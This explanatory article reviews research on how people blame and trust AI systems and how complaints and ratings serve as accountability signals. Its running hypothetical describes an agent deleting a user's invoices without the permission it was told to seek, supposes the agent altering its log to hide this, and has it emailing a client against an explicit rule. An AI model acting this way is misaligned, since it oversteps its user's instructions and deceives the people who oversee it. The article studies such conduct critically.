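# Blame, trust and the public signals of AI misbehaviour

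## What are blame, trust and accountability signals?

Blame is a judgment that an agent is at fault for a particular bad act or outcome. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to an agent because one expects it to act well in future. Psychologists developed theories of both by studying people, and have since applied them to machines, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both matter for the oversight of AI because regulators and developers learn about misbehaving systems partly through complaints, incident reports and user ratings. People must find fault before they complain, and their trust in a product can affect how they rate it.

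In a hypothetical case, an accountant uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on her computer, to tidy a folder of client records. She tells it to ask before deleting anything. The agent deletes forty invoices as duplicates without asking, and twelve of them are not duplicates. She restores the files from a backup and tells a colleague that the agent is to blame. She does not complain to the company that sells it, and the next morning she gives the agent another folder to tidy.

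### Blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the Path Model, an influential account of how people come to assign blame for human conduct. It distinguishes blame, which always targets an agent, from anger, which can be directed at anything, including the weather, and from judgments of wrongness, which concern actions. Blame also needs grounds. A person may say that an act is just wrong without giving a reason, but other people will not accept "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why".

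The path begins when someone notices an event that breaks a norm. The accountant finds invoices missing and looks for an agent who caused the loss. If a failing disk destroyed the files, she may be angry or worried, but she has nobody to blame and the process stops. If she finds an agent, she considers whether it acted intentionally, and the model then splits into two branches.

When an act is intentional, people consider the agent's reasons. Good reasons, such as self-defence or a greater good, nearly eliminate blame, while selfish or vengeful ones increase it. When an outcome is unintentional, people consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it, and then whether the agent could have foreseen it and was physically able to stop it. They blame the agent only if it had both the obligation and the capacity. People tend to consider obligation first because it takes less information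 to judge. For example, everyone knows that drivers must avoid pedestrians, but judging whether a particular driver could have braked in time requires more information. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence on obligation is sparse, since most experiments use stories in which the agent plainly had a duty.

A single event can fit either branch, as the deleted invoices show. The agent seems to have issued the delete command intentionally, and apparently for a fairly good reason, which was to tidy the folder as the accountant had asked. The loss of twelve genuine invoices looks like an accident, but the agent had a duty to prevent it, because she had told it to ask, and the capacity to do so, because it could have stopped and asked. How much she blames the agent may depend on which description she accepts.

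The Path Model requires an agent that can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people excuse infants. Whether the model applies to machines has to be tested. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024) did so in two experiments. In the second, 501 people sorted pictures of mushrooms with the help of an AI app, then read a story in which the app's mistake led to a friend being poisoned. Participants who held the AI system responsible for its actions blamed it more and were more likely to credit it with a mind and with decisions of its own. Participants blamed themselves more if they thought they could have spotted the error. These results fit the model's emphasis on capacity, but correlations among answers to an invented story cannot show that people went through the model's steps in order. Findings on robots are also mixed. *Who is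 responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reviews findings that people hold robots more responsible when the robots seem more autonomous, but it also cites an experiment in which people attributed more responsibility to partners they perceived as having less agency.

Psychologists also dispute the order of the steps. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) argues that people react to a harmful event spontaneously and then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming someone. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the Path Model, describes a process that moves back and forth between blame, causes and thoughts about what might have happened instead. The Path Model is less rigid than these criticisms might suggest, because people can depart from its default order, for example when they already know the agent's reasons. If Alicke is right, a user who already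 dislikes an AI company may see stronger evidence of fault in a log of events than another user would, and a regulator who receives the complaint sees only the user's conclusion.

Private blame must also become public before outsiders can learn from it. Malle and colleagues distinguish blame as a private judgment from blame as an act of criticism, which has its own rules. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later restatement of the theory, stresses that criticism can harm the critic, the accused and the community, so communities expect critics to produce evidence. The accountant formed her judgment in a minute and told a colleague. To make a formal complaint, she would have had to work out what went wrong and where to send the complaint, so her blame, however strong, left no public trace.

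### Trust and reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, supplied a definition that researchers on AI still use. Trust, on their account, is one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. They give it three grounds:

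- Ability means skill within a particular domain. An agent may be excellent at matching invoices and poor at judging which files are safe to delete.
- Benevolence means that the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity means that the other party keeps to principles that the person finds acceptable. Consistency between words and actions counts here.

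The three can vary independently. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most when they know little about the other party. Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to software, because a user may doubt that a program wants anything and look instead at the motives of the company behind it. The question "do you trust it?" could then be about either the program or the company.

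Mayer and colleagues wrote about relationships at work between parties who appear to act of their own will. They point out that a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), extended the concept to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a piece of automation, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects the two definitions by saying that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, and the willingness results.

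Reliance differs from both because it is something people do. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person compares their trust with the risk they see in the situation and takes the risk only if their trust is greater. Someone can therefore keep using a system they have come to trust less if they also see less risk. The accountant, for example, may have set up an hourly backup. She may also keep using the system because she has no other tool or because her manager insists on it. Mayer and colleagues mention outside controls and a lack of alternatives as reasons why people cooperate with someone they do not trust. Lee and See note that operators may also not use a system they trust if they lack the time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit.

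In the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 14,304 people said how far they trust the output of AI tools at work. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Another 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks. Yet 73% of respondents who use AI coding assistants or agents use them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). These figures come from separate questions, so they don't show how many people rely daily on a tool they distrust, but they make it very likely that most daily users attach conditions to their trust.

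The same survey shows how much a trust figure depends on which answers it counts. Stack Overflow's headline figure is that more than 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI output. This combines four answers, three of which limit that trust to output that is easy to verify, to low-risk tasks, or to uses that don't involve an important decision. Mayer and colleagues had warned that the question "do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?".

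### How blame and trust come apart

Blame here concerns one past act or outcome. Ordinary usage is broader, since people also blame one another for attitudes and character, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) notes. Trust concerns future acts, but it is connected to blame because people use the past to predict the future. In the trust model, when someone takes a risk and it turns out badly, they revise their view of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity, and the revised view affects their trust the next time.

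This often makes blame and trust change together. Mayer and colleagues describe employees who doubt a manager's integrity after an inconsistent decision, then learn that the order came from higher up. They then stop blaming the manager and doubting the manager's integrity. But one judgment can also change without the other. If the company behind the accountant's agent adds a lock that prevents any deletion without her approval, she has good reason to expect better of the agent in future, though it is still just as much at fault for the earlier deletion. If she instead finds that her own instruction was garbled, she may blame the agent less but still expect it to mishandle the next garbled instruction.

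When researchers write that blame and trust "come apart", they can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The mildest claim is that blame and trust are only loosely correlated. Several experiments have found that people who blame an AI system more tend to trust it less, but one score does not predict the other very accurately. With a correlation of −0.4, for instance, differences in blame account for 16% of the variance in trust (the square of 0.4).

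A different claim is that one event or message changes the two judgments by different amounts, or changes only one of them. For example, an apology might restore some trust and leave blame where it was. To show this, an experimenter has to vary the message and measure both judgments. The mushroom experiments illustrate the blame half of such a test. In the first, which had 410 participants, visual explanations of the app's classifications lowered blame of the AI system from 4.15 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale, though Mara and colleagues did not find the effect again when they tested three kinds of explanation separately. They published the trust results elsewhere, so the blame scores alone cannot show whether the explanations affected the two judgments differently. A correlation between trust and blame could not show this either, because the correlation within a group would stay the same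 if an apology raised everyone's trust by exactly one point and left blame unchanged.

The strongest claim is that more blame goes with more trust. This requires a positive correlation, not just a weak negative one. The theories allow for such a result because trust and blame both depend partly on perceived ability. Someone who thinks an agent is highly capable has a reason to trust it and, by the capacity step of the Path Model, a reason to blame it when it fails to prevent a harm. But the failure may also lower that person's estimate of its ability. Higher trust before a failure might therefore go with more blame afterwards, even if higher trust measured after the failure goes with less blame.

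### Accountability signals and misbehaviour

An accountability signal is information that outsiders use to judge whether an AI system, or the company behind it, is behaving badly. Some of these companies are developers, which build the systems, and some are deployers, which offer them to users; one company may be both. The main signals are these:

- Complaints go from users to companies and regulators, who use them to find problems they did not know about.
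- Ratings and satisfaction surveys help buyers and product teams compare systems; the 62% of respondents to Stack Overflow who view AI tools favourably is a figure of this sort.
- Incident reports describe particular failures or near misses, and regulators and safety researchers use them to look for patterns.
- Lawsuits and insurance claims put a failure before courts, which decide who must pay, and before insurers, who price the risk.
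- Company disclosures, such as published test results and accounts of past failures, inform customers, investors and regulators.
- Independent tests and audits let regulators and large customers check a company's statements against what the system does.

Judging how good these signals are requires a definition of misbehaviour that does not depend on any signal. Misbehaviour here means conduct by an AI system that breaks its instructions, its developer's stated rules or the law, whether or not anyone notices or suffers harm. An instruction counts only if the rules and the law allow the system to follow it, since otherwise refusing to help with fraud would be misbehaviour.

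By this definition, the accountant's agent misbehaved when it deleted a file without asking. It would have misbehaved just as much if all forty invoices had been true duplicates, though the accountant might have been pleased with the result. Users can also complain when an agent has not misbehaved, for example by reporting it as broken when it correctly declines to delete records that the law requires a firm to keep.

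The definition has weaknesses. Instructions can be ambiguous, and laws differ between countries. Developers write their own rules, so a company with few or vague rules can have less misbehaviour under this definition than a stricter competitor whose system acts the same way. A fair comparison between two companies' systems has to apply the same rules to both.

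## Do people trust an AI system less when they blame it more?

In experiments that measured both blame and trust, people who blamed an AI system more tended to trust it less, but the link was moderate and had exceptions. Most of the evidence comes from a research group at Cardiff University. Its participants read about road incidents in which the driver is either a person or an autonomous system, then rate how much they blame the driver and how much they would trust that driver in future. Because the same people give both ratings, the group can calculate how strongly blame and trust are correlated.

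### Matched crashes with human and autonomous drivers

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people in the UK short illustrated stories about a car called Vehicle X. Half read that an experienced driver was at the wheel, and half that an advanced autonomous computer system was in control. Both drivers had "an impeccable safety record", and the stories were otherwise identical. In one, a child runs out from between parked cars and Vehicle X swerves left, ending in a near miss, a collision with a parked car, or a collision that also injures the passenger. Each person judged six such hazards, including a deer and a falling tree, each with all three endings. On 11-point scales, they rated blame and how far they trusted the driver or system to operate safely in the future.

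In five of the six hazards, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver for doing the same thing. They did so after collisions but not after near misses. They also trusted the system less than the human driver, though the gap was smaller after near misses.

In the sixth hazard, pedestrians crossed in front of a stopped bus as Vehicle X went past. Participants blamed the human driver more than the autonomous system. The gap in trust narrowed, but they still trusted the human driver more, so trust did not simply follow blame.

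Zhang and colleagues thought the explanation was that people expect human and computer drivers to be good at different things. A stopped bus suggests that passengers may be about to cross the road, and people expect a human driver to anticipate this. A deer leaps out without warning, so people expect a computer to do better because it reacts faster.

A further experiment tested this idea with another 200 people and four hazards, each written in a strong-clue and a weak-clue version. In one strong-clue story, a pedestrian stands at the kerb facing the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the weak-clue version, the pedestrian faces away and then steps backwards into the road. Participants blamed the autonomous system more when the clue was weak and the human driver more when it was strong. The effect was small but in the predicted direction. Trust changed in a similar way, but less.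 A strong clue reduced participants' preference for the human driver without reversing it.

The same change to a story can therefore affect blame and trust by different amounts. In the bus story, the driver that people blamed more was also the one they trusted more. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that more blame goes with more trust, but it compares two kinds of driver. Across the stories as a whole, people who blamed the autonomous system more still trusted it less.

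Not every experiment has found that expectations work this way. Zhang and colleagues cite one by Franklin and colleagues in which blame decreased by the same amount for human and automated drivers as the situation became more difficult. They reply that difficulty is too crude a measure, because a situation can be hard in many ways. *The Blame Game* (2021), by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, is an early report on the same 206 people, so it does not independently confirm the bus result.

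### Vehicles that bend the rules

The group later studied what it calls discretionary actions, in which a driver departs from normal driving to avoid a danger or keep traffic moving. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 129, 152 and 171 people. Each experiment used nine situations, some of them emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and others slower, such as a cyclist holding up traffic or an ambulance trying to get through a jam.

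In the first experiment, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which British law allows when it is safe. Participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more than the human driver in emergencies, but there was no reliable difference in the slower situations. They trusted the autonomous vehicle about two points less on the 11-point scale (5.2 against 7.3). This gap was similar in both kinds of situation, so in the slower ones they trusted the autonomous vehicle less even though they did not reliably blame it more.

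In the second experiment, the vehicle illegally crossed solid double lines. Participants now blamed the autonomous vehicle more than the human driver in both kinds of situation, with averages of 4.5 and 3.9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people see machines as rule-followers and so find it harder to excuse them for breaking a rule.

If that were the whole explanation, people would be lenient towards a machine that keeps to the rule. The third experiment tested this by having the vehicle stay in its lane, sometimes with bad results. But participants again blamed the autonomous vehicle more than the human driver, and trusted it less (5.6 against 7.4). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people judged mainly by the outcome.

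The outcome had a large effect on blame. In the second experiment, average blame was 5.5 after a collision and 2.9 after a near miss, although the vehicle had made the same decision in both cases and only the later behaviour of another road user differed. In the first experiment, participants who read about legal manoeuvres that ended in near misses trusted autonomous vehicles in general more than they had before reading. They seem to have taken a near miss as evidence that the vehicle could cope, whereas safety specialists often treat one as a sign of a defect.

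### How strong the link is

The table gives the correlations for people who judged an autonomous vehicle. "Prior acceptance" covers two questions that participants answered before reading any stories: how much they trusted autonomous vehicle technology and how likely they would be to use it.

| Experiment | People | Blame and later trust | Prior acceptance and later trust | Prior acceptance and blame |
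|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched crashes (2023) | 103 | −0.31 to −0.49 | 0.50 to 0.62 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Legal line crossing (2026) | 65 | −0.58 | 0.61 | −0.13 and −0.11 |
| Illegal line crossing (2026) | 76 | −0.61 | 0.44 and 0.57 | −0.10 and −0.15 |
| Staying in lane (2026) | 86 | −0.49 | 0.44 | 0.19 and 0.14 |

Every correlation between blame and later trust is negative. In the matched crashes, the correlations range from −0.31 to −0.49, depending on how the story ended. How much people blamed the vehicle therefore accounted for only about 10% to 24% of the variation in their trust (the correlations squared). The rest reflects other factors, including measurement error.

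The 2026 correlations are stronger and account for 24% to 37% of the variance. Part of the increase may come from how the correlations were calculated. The 2023 paper gives a separate figure for each ending, while the 2026 figures appear to combine people who read about bad outcomes with people who read about good ones. A collision raises blame and lowers trust, so combining the groups produces a stronger correlation than among people who all read the same ending.

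Blame and trust were more closely linked for human drivers, particularly in the 2026 experiments, where the correlations ran from −0.72 to −0.81. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most people know some human drivers are good and others bad, so they learn something about a particular driver from a crash. They may see autonomous vehicles as all much alike, so their trust in any one of them depends largely on what they already think of the technology. This would also mean that one vehicle's crash could damage trust in vehicles made by other companies. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

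The figures for prior acceptance fit this. In the matched crashes, people's prior trust in the technology correlated with their trust in the vehicle after an incident at 0.58 to 0.62, more strongly than blame did. Prior trust hardly predicted blame, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07. The 2026 experiments found no significant link with blame either, and its direction varied between experiments. Samples of this size could easily miss a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

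In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. As in most of the driving stories, they blamed AI advisers more than human ones and trusted them less. But unlike in Zhang and colleagues' study, people with positive attitudes towards AI blamed the adviser less. Perhaps prior attitudes have more influence when a story leaves more room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fault in their crash stories may not have been ambiguous enough for attitudes to matter.

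### Consequences for counts built on blame

None of these experiments gave participants a chance to complain about the AI system. But if we assume that people complain when they blame a system strongly enough, we can work out what a count of complaints would track.

The near-zero correlation between prior trust and blame gives some support for using complaint counts as a signal of AI misbehaviour. If it holds outside the laboratory, a rise in complaints is unlikely to reflect only a worsening public attitude to AI. Trust surveys are much more vulnerable to that problem, because people's trust in a particular system depends heavily on their attitude to AI as a whole. Trust in a system could fall after a widely reported accident elsewhere, even if the system's own behaviour had not changed.

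Two accountants might use the same agent, which deletes files without permission in both offices. One has a backup and loses nothing, while the other loses a client. The driving experiments suggest that the second accountant will blame the agent far more, even though the misbehaviour was identical. A count of complaints would then include the cases that ended badly and miss many of the others, though a regulator looking for faults would want to know about both.

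Expectations also distort blame, because people blame a machine more for failing at something they think machines do well. An agent might therefore attract more blame for an arithmetic error than for misjudging the tone of a letter to a grieving client, even if the letter does more damage. As systems improve, users come to expect more of them, so complaints about a type of failure could rise even if the failure is no more frequent.

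A regulator also cannot substitute one measure for the other. The slower situations in the 2026 experiments show that people may trust a machine much less than a person while blaming the two about equally, so a low number of complaints would not reveal the distrust.

### Blame and reliance in a shared task

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less...* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people worked with an AI partner and could influence what happened, unlike readers of a story. The study is in human-autonomy teaming, a field that examines teams in which at least one person and one autonomous agent have distinct roles. Participants guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simple air-traffic game while the partner recommended routes. The partner appeared either as a man with a recorded voice or as a silent machine, and wore one, two or three stars to show its military rank.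 Participants held two stars. All the partners made mistakes at the same rate.

After each of 24 short missions, participants rated how much the partner was to blame for the team's errors. Gall and Stanton counted an accepted recommendation as a sign of trust. Strictly speaking, this measures reliance, since a participant short of time may accept advice without trusting it. Participants accepted about a fifth of the recommendations.

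Participants relied more on the human-like partner when it had a low rank. The odds that they would accept its advice were about 1.5 times those for the human-like partner with three stars, and they blamed it less, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. This is the usual pattern, in which more trust goes with less blame. It did not hold for the machine-like partners, where participants relied more on the low-ranking machine than on the high-ranking one but showed no significant difference in blame.

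Gall and Stanton report no correlation between blame and trust. Their analysis of trust covers 8,195 decisions by just 31 people and does not seem to account for each person making many of them, so it probably makes the results look more certain than they are. One participant explained blaming a high-ranking partner by writing "Expected more from 3-star agents", which fits the idea that high expectations increase blame. However, Gall and Stanton found no difference between partners with different numbers of stars in how far participants regarded them as leaders or followers. They suggest that the question measured performance rather than rank, but they also advise caution about every result that involves rank.

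### Distrust before anything goes wrong

People can also distrust an AI system that they think has done nothing wrong. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first two, participants said what they thought should be done in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a character can redirect poisonous gas away from six hospital patients into a room where it will kill one soldier. Participants then read advice from either a human or an AI adviser and rated how trustworthy the adviser was.

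Participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one even when both gave the same advice, and this remained true after Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Participants who had agreed with an AI adviser were also more likely than those who had agreed with a human one to expect to disagree with their adviser about a different moral problem in future. Myers and Everett interpret this as a belief that good advice from an AI is more likely to be a fluke. The effect was small in the first study and somewhat larger in the second.

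Blame for a past failure seems unlikely to explain this result, since the participants had just endorsed what the adviser said. However, the studies measured how much people would blame someone who followed the advice, not how much they blamed the adviser. Participants blamed a person more for following an AI than for following a human. Distrust of a system may therefore lead people to blame its users, even when the advice is the same.

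The last two studies suggest where some of the distrust comes from. Participants compared several unlabelled advisers and guessed which was human and which was an AI. In the larger study, with 377 people, almost half thought the AI was most likely the adviser that always recommended sacrificing one person to save more people. Participants placed the most trust in the adviser that always refused. Many people apparently expect a machine to calculate the greater good, and they are wary of advisers who do so. In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, this looks more like a doubt about benevolence or integrity than about ability.

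### Could trust increase blame?

The correlations above concern trust after a failure, but trust before a failure might work differently. Someone who trusted a system enough to let it work unsupervised may feel more let down when it fails than someone who expected little of it. If so, the users who trusted a system most would criticize it most harshly, and a company with a good reputation could receive more complaints than a competitor with a worse system.

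There are two main arguments for this. The first relies on expectations. Under the Path Model, the more capable people think an agent is, the less excuse it has for failing to prevent a harm. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with strong and weak clues offers some support, because blame shifted towards the driver people would expect to handle the situation better. But they varied the situation and inferred what people expected. People may also believe that a machine reacts quickly without trusting it overall, as the lower trust ratings for autonomous vehicles show.

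The second argument is that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, as the philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. On this view, people can rely on objects but not trust them, so an AI system that fails may disappoint its users but does not betray them.

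Yet people sometimes react to products as if the products could betray them. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) offered participants a choice between two cars. One had an airbag that gave better protection overall but carried a 0.01% risk of killing someone who would otherwise have survived. Most preferred the other car, although it was more dangerous overall. Participants also assigned more punishment for the same harmful act when it broke a duty or promise to protect. The finding about punishment is more relevant to blame because it concerns how people respond after harm has happened.

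Economists have found a similar aversion between people. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) offered people in six countries a risk in which either another person or chance decided the result, and asked how likely a good result had to be before they would take it. People were less willing to take the same risk when it depended on another person. Other motives, such as a general dislike of losses, could have contributed to this difference. A later laboratory experiment, *What you don't know won't hurt you*, separated betrayal aversion from such motives and still found a substantial effect.

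Little of this argument has direct support from experiments on AI. The driving experiments offer only indirect evidence that expected capability affects blame. They are the most direct test of whether prior trust affects blame, and they found almost no relationship. In the study of medical advice, people who liked AI blamed it less, the opposite of what the betrayal argument predicts. None of the experiments on AI described here measured whether people felt betrayed. It is also unclear whether people would treat an autonomous car as they treat another person in a betrayal experiment, or as they treat chance.

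Trust could affect blame even if the correlation between them is near zero, because it could have two opposing effects that cancel out. A trusting user may feel more let down by a failure but also be more willing to look for an excuse. The driving experiments could not easily separate these effects, because all participants were told that the driver had an impeccable record, which may have raised expectations even among people who distrusted the technology. A better test would randomly give participants either good or weak grounds to trust a system, then show both groups the same failure. If the group with good grounds blamed the system more, trust would have increased blame.

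### Limits of the evidence

Most of these results come from vignette studies, in which people read a short invented case and judge it. Researchers can change one detail, such as who is driving, and keep everything else the same. But participants learn exactly what happened, which makes blame easier to assign than in practice, where a user may not know whether the system, the instructions or another person caused the problem. Participants have also lost nothing, so the studies may underestimate how strongly people react to real harm. Zhang and colleagues expected the link between blame and trust to be stronger in more realistic simulations.

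The driving experiments measured each judgment with a single question after each story. Single questions produce more random error than longer scales, which tends to weaken correlations. But people answered the two questions close together and on similar scales, and some may have tried to be consistent, which would strengthen the correlations. The participants were UK residents recruited online, judging fully autonomous cars that most of them had probably never used. People who work with an AI assistant every day have their own experience of its successes and failures, so their trust may depend less on their opinion of the technology in general.

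The correlations also cannot show which judgment affects the other. Participants gave both ratings after the same story, so a serious crash could have raised blame and lowered trust separately. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite patterns in the ratings as a sign of a close causal connection, and blame may well reduce trust. An experimenter could test this by changing something that affects only blame, for example by revealing afterwards that another driver had caused the crash, and then measuring whether trust recovered.

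## Can trust return while blame remains?

Trust repair is researchers' term for anything a person, company or machine says or does to win back trust after a failure. The most familiar example is an apology. It admits fault, which gives the listener a reason to blame the speaker, but it also suggests that the speaker will do better, which gives the listener a reason to trust. Suppose the accountant's agent tells her that it deleted the invoices without asking, that the mistake was its own, and that it will ask next time. She is now more certain that the agent was at fault, but she may also be more willing to give it the next folder.

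Trust repair is therefore the clearest case where one message might affect blame and trust differently. Much of the theory comes from experiments on how people judge each other, which researchers later adapted to robots.

### Apologies and denials

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with an accusation from her last job that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In half of the films, she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough (a competence violation). In the other half, she was accused of misfiling the return on purpose (an integrity violation). The applicant either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and attributed the accusation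 to office politics.

The students could not tell whether the accusation was true. In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same films and then read a ruling from the state accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings, on seven-point scales, of the applicant's integrity and of the students' willingness to hire her. The unproven ratings come from the first experiment and the guilty ratings from the second.

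| Accusation | Response | Integrity, unproven | Hiring, unproven | Integrity, guilty | Hiring, guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Misfiled on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

While the accusation remained unproven, an apology worked better than a denial for a competence violation, and the reverse was true for an integrity violation. The effect was strong for perceived integrity, weaker for hiring, and absent from ratings of the applicant's competence.

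The ratings after a guilty ruling are more informative about blame. Neither experiment measured how much the students blamed the applicant, but everyone who read that ruling had the same grounds for holding her at fault for the tax return. Even so, students were much more willing to hire her if she had apologised than if she had denied the accusation. This was true even when she admitted to cheating on purpose. Students then rated her integrity low (2.63), but their willingness to hire her was close to the middle of the scale (4.07). However, part of the difference between apology and denial must reflect a second offence, because an applicant who denied a true accusation had also lied to the recruiter.

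Kim and colleagues worried that guilty people have little to lose by denying an integrity violation, since students rated the liar and the confessed cheat almost equally on integrity. The hiring ratings suggest that the liar does lose something once the facts come out, though the table also suggests that denying the violation helps a guilty person if the facts stay hidden.

Neither response restored trust completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of incompetence cut average willingness to hire from 5.28 to 3.26. In the main experiment, the average after an apology was 4.56, a recovery of a little under two-thirds of the loss. This figure is rough because it compares different groups of students.

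### Why people read the two kinds of failure differently

Kim and colleagues drew on a 1979 theory by the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer to explain the pattern. The theory describes what people infer from a single act. People assume that only a skilled person can do a difficult thing well, but that anyone can do it badly on an off day, so they take one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as only weak evidence that someone lacks it. They reason the other way about honesty. They assume that a dishonest person will often behave honestly, for example when someone is watching, but that an honest person will not cheat in any situation, so they treat one dishonest act as much stronger evidence of character than one honest act.

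An apology confirms guilt and signals better conduct to come. Admitting guilt does little harm after a competence violation, because one mistake is weak evidence about a person's skill and people can believe that the next attempt will go better. After an integrity violation, the admission gives people the evidence they find most telling, and later good conduct does little to outweigh it, whereas a denial leaves some doubt about guilt.

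The same reasoning might apply to AI agents. An agent that deleted genuine invoices because it mistook them for duplicates could win back trust by sorting the next thousand correctly. If it had also altered its log to hide the deletions, a thousand correct sorts might show only that it behaves well when someone is checking. But the assumption about skill may fit software less well than people. A person can have an off day, but users may expect a program that fails once to fail again on the same kind of file, so one error could count for more against a machine than against a person.

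### Accepting the fault or pointing elsewhere

A person can apologise without accepting all of the fault. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, asked 189 college students to play the manager in a similar filmed scenario, again about hiring an accountant who had misfiled a tax return for a previous employer. This time the applicant always apologised, but either accepted the fault entirely or pointed to outside causes, as someone might by saying they were misinformed.

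After a competence violation, accepting the fault repaired trust better. After an integrity violation, pointing to outside causes did better.

The result for competence shows that a speaker can sometimes regain trust while still being blamed. This may be because the speaker can fix an internal fault. An applicant who admits misreading a rule can learn it, but one who was misinformed could be misinformed again.

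The result for integrity is more surprising, because people are least likely to believe an excuse that blames circumstances after an integrity violation, which is when the speaker most needs one. Few managers would readily accept that circumstances made an accountant cheat. Kim and colleagues conclude that being guilty of an integrity violation damages trust so much that even a doubtful excuse may be worth making.

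Organisations may face a different trade-off when they apologise. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) reports an experiment with 368 people that compared three responses to an organisation's ethical failure, namely an apology, an excuse and a refusal to accept responsibility. People found the apology more credible than the other responses, which helped to repair trust, but it also led them to hold the organisation more responsible, which damaged trust.

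The first effect counts against a rule that organisations should never apologise for an integrity violation. The second is the harm that Kim and colleagues' theory predicts. Which effect is larger probably depends on what people already know. If investigators have published the evidence, an apology adds little evidence of guilt, while refusing to apologise looks evasive.

The experiment is also unusually direct evidence that one message can make judgments of blame and trust diverge. The apology gave people a reason to trust, but it also increased perceived responsibility, which is close to blame.

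### Justifying a choice

Apologies suit mistakes, but an AI system may also break a rule deliberately because it gives priority to another. Phillips and Malle (2025) studied this case in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, which reports three experiments with 3,596 people in total. The robots in these experiments face two conflicting norms and must violate one to uphold the other, so some people will disapprove whatever the robot does. Malle also helped develop the Path Model of blame.

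Phillips and Malle distinguish explaining an action, which means saying why the agent acted, from justifying it, which also means saying which norms or values the action upheld. Suppose the accountant has told her agent never to contact clients, but it emails one who is about to pay a fraudulent invoice. The agent could explain that the payment was due in ten minutes and the accountant was not answering her messages. To justify the email, it would also have to say that it put protecting the client from a loss above the rule against contact.

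Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations alone did. This held even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the specific act while recognizing that it is generally competent to make trustworthy decisions. In the example, the accountant might still think the agent should have obeyed her, but she has learned that it weighs sensible considerations when rules conflict.

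Of all the research on machines described here, this comes closest to showing that trust can return while blame remains. But the justifications also reduced disapproval, so it does not show that blame stays the same. The Path Model predicts this, because good reasons lessen blame for intentional acts. Even with a good justification, the email to the client would still count as misbehaviour, because it broke an instruction that the agent was free to follow.

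*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for deliberate choices. In this computer-based experiment, participants on a simulated military mission followed a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner told them either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants repeatedly rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three grounds of trust in Mayer and colleagues' model.

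Explaining an error repaired all three ratings, but explaining a choice repaired only perceived ability. The results did not differ between human and robot partners.

The partner's account of its choice looks much like a justification, since it named the goal the partner had put first. Perhaps it failed to restore belief in the partner's benevolence and integrity because the choice had put the participants in danger. Phillips and Malle's participants judged a robot as observers, and people may find a reason easier to respect when someone else suffers the consequences. The two studies also measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. In both, people credited the machine with ability after it explained a deliberate choice.

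Kox and colleagues add that a robot's priorities ultimately come from the people who built it. A user who rejects those priorities may lose trust in the developer too, and a message from the robot may do little to restore that trust.

### A robot that breaks its promise

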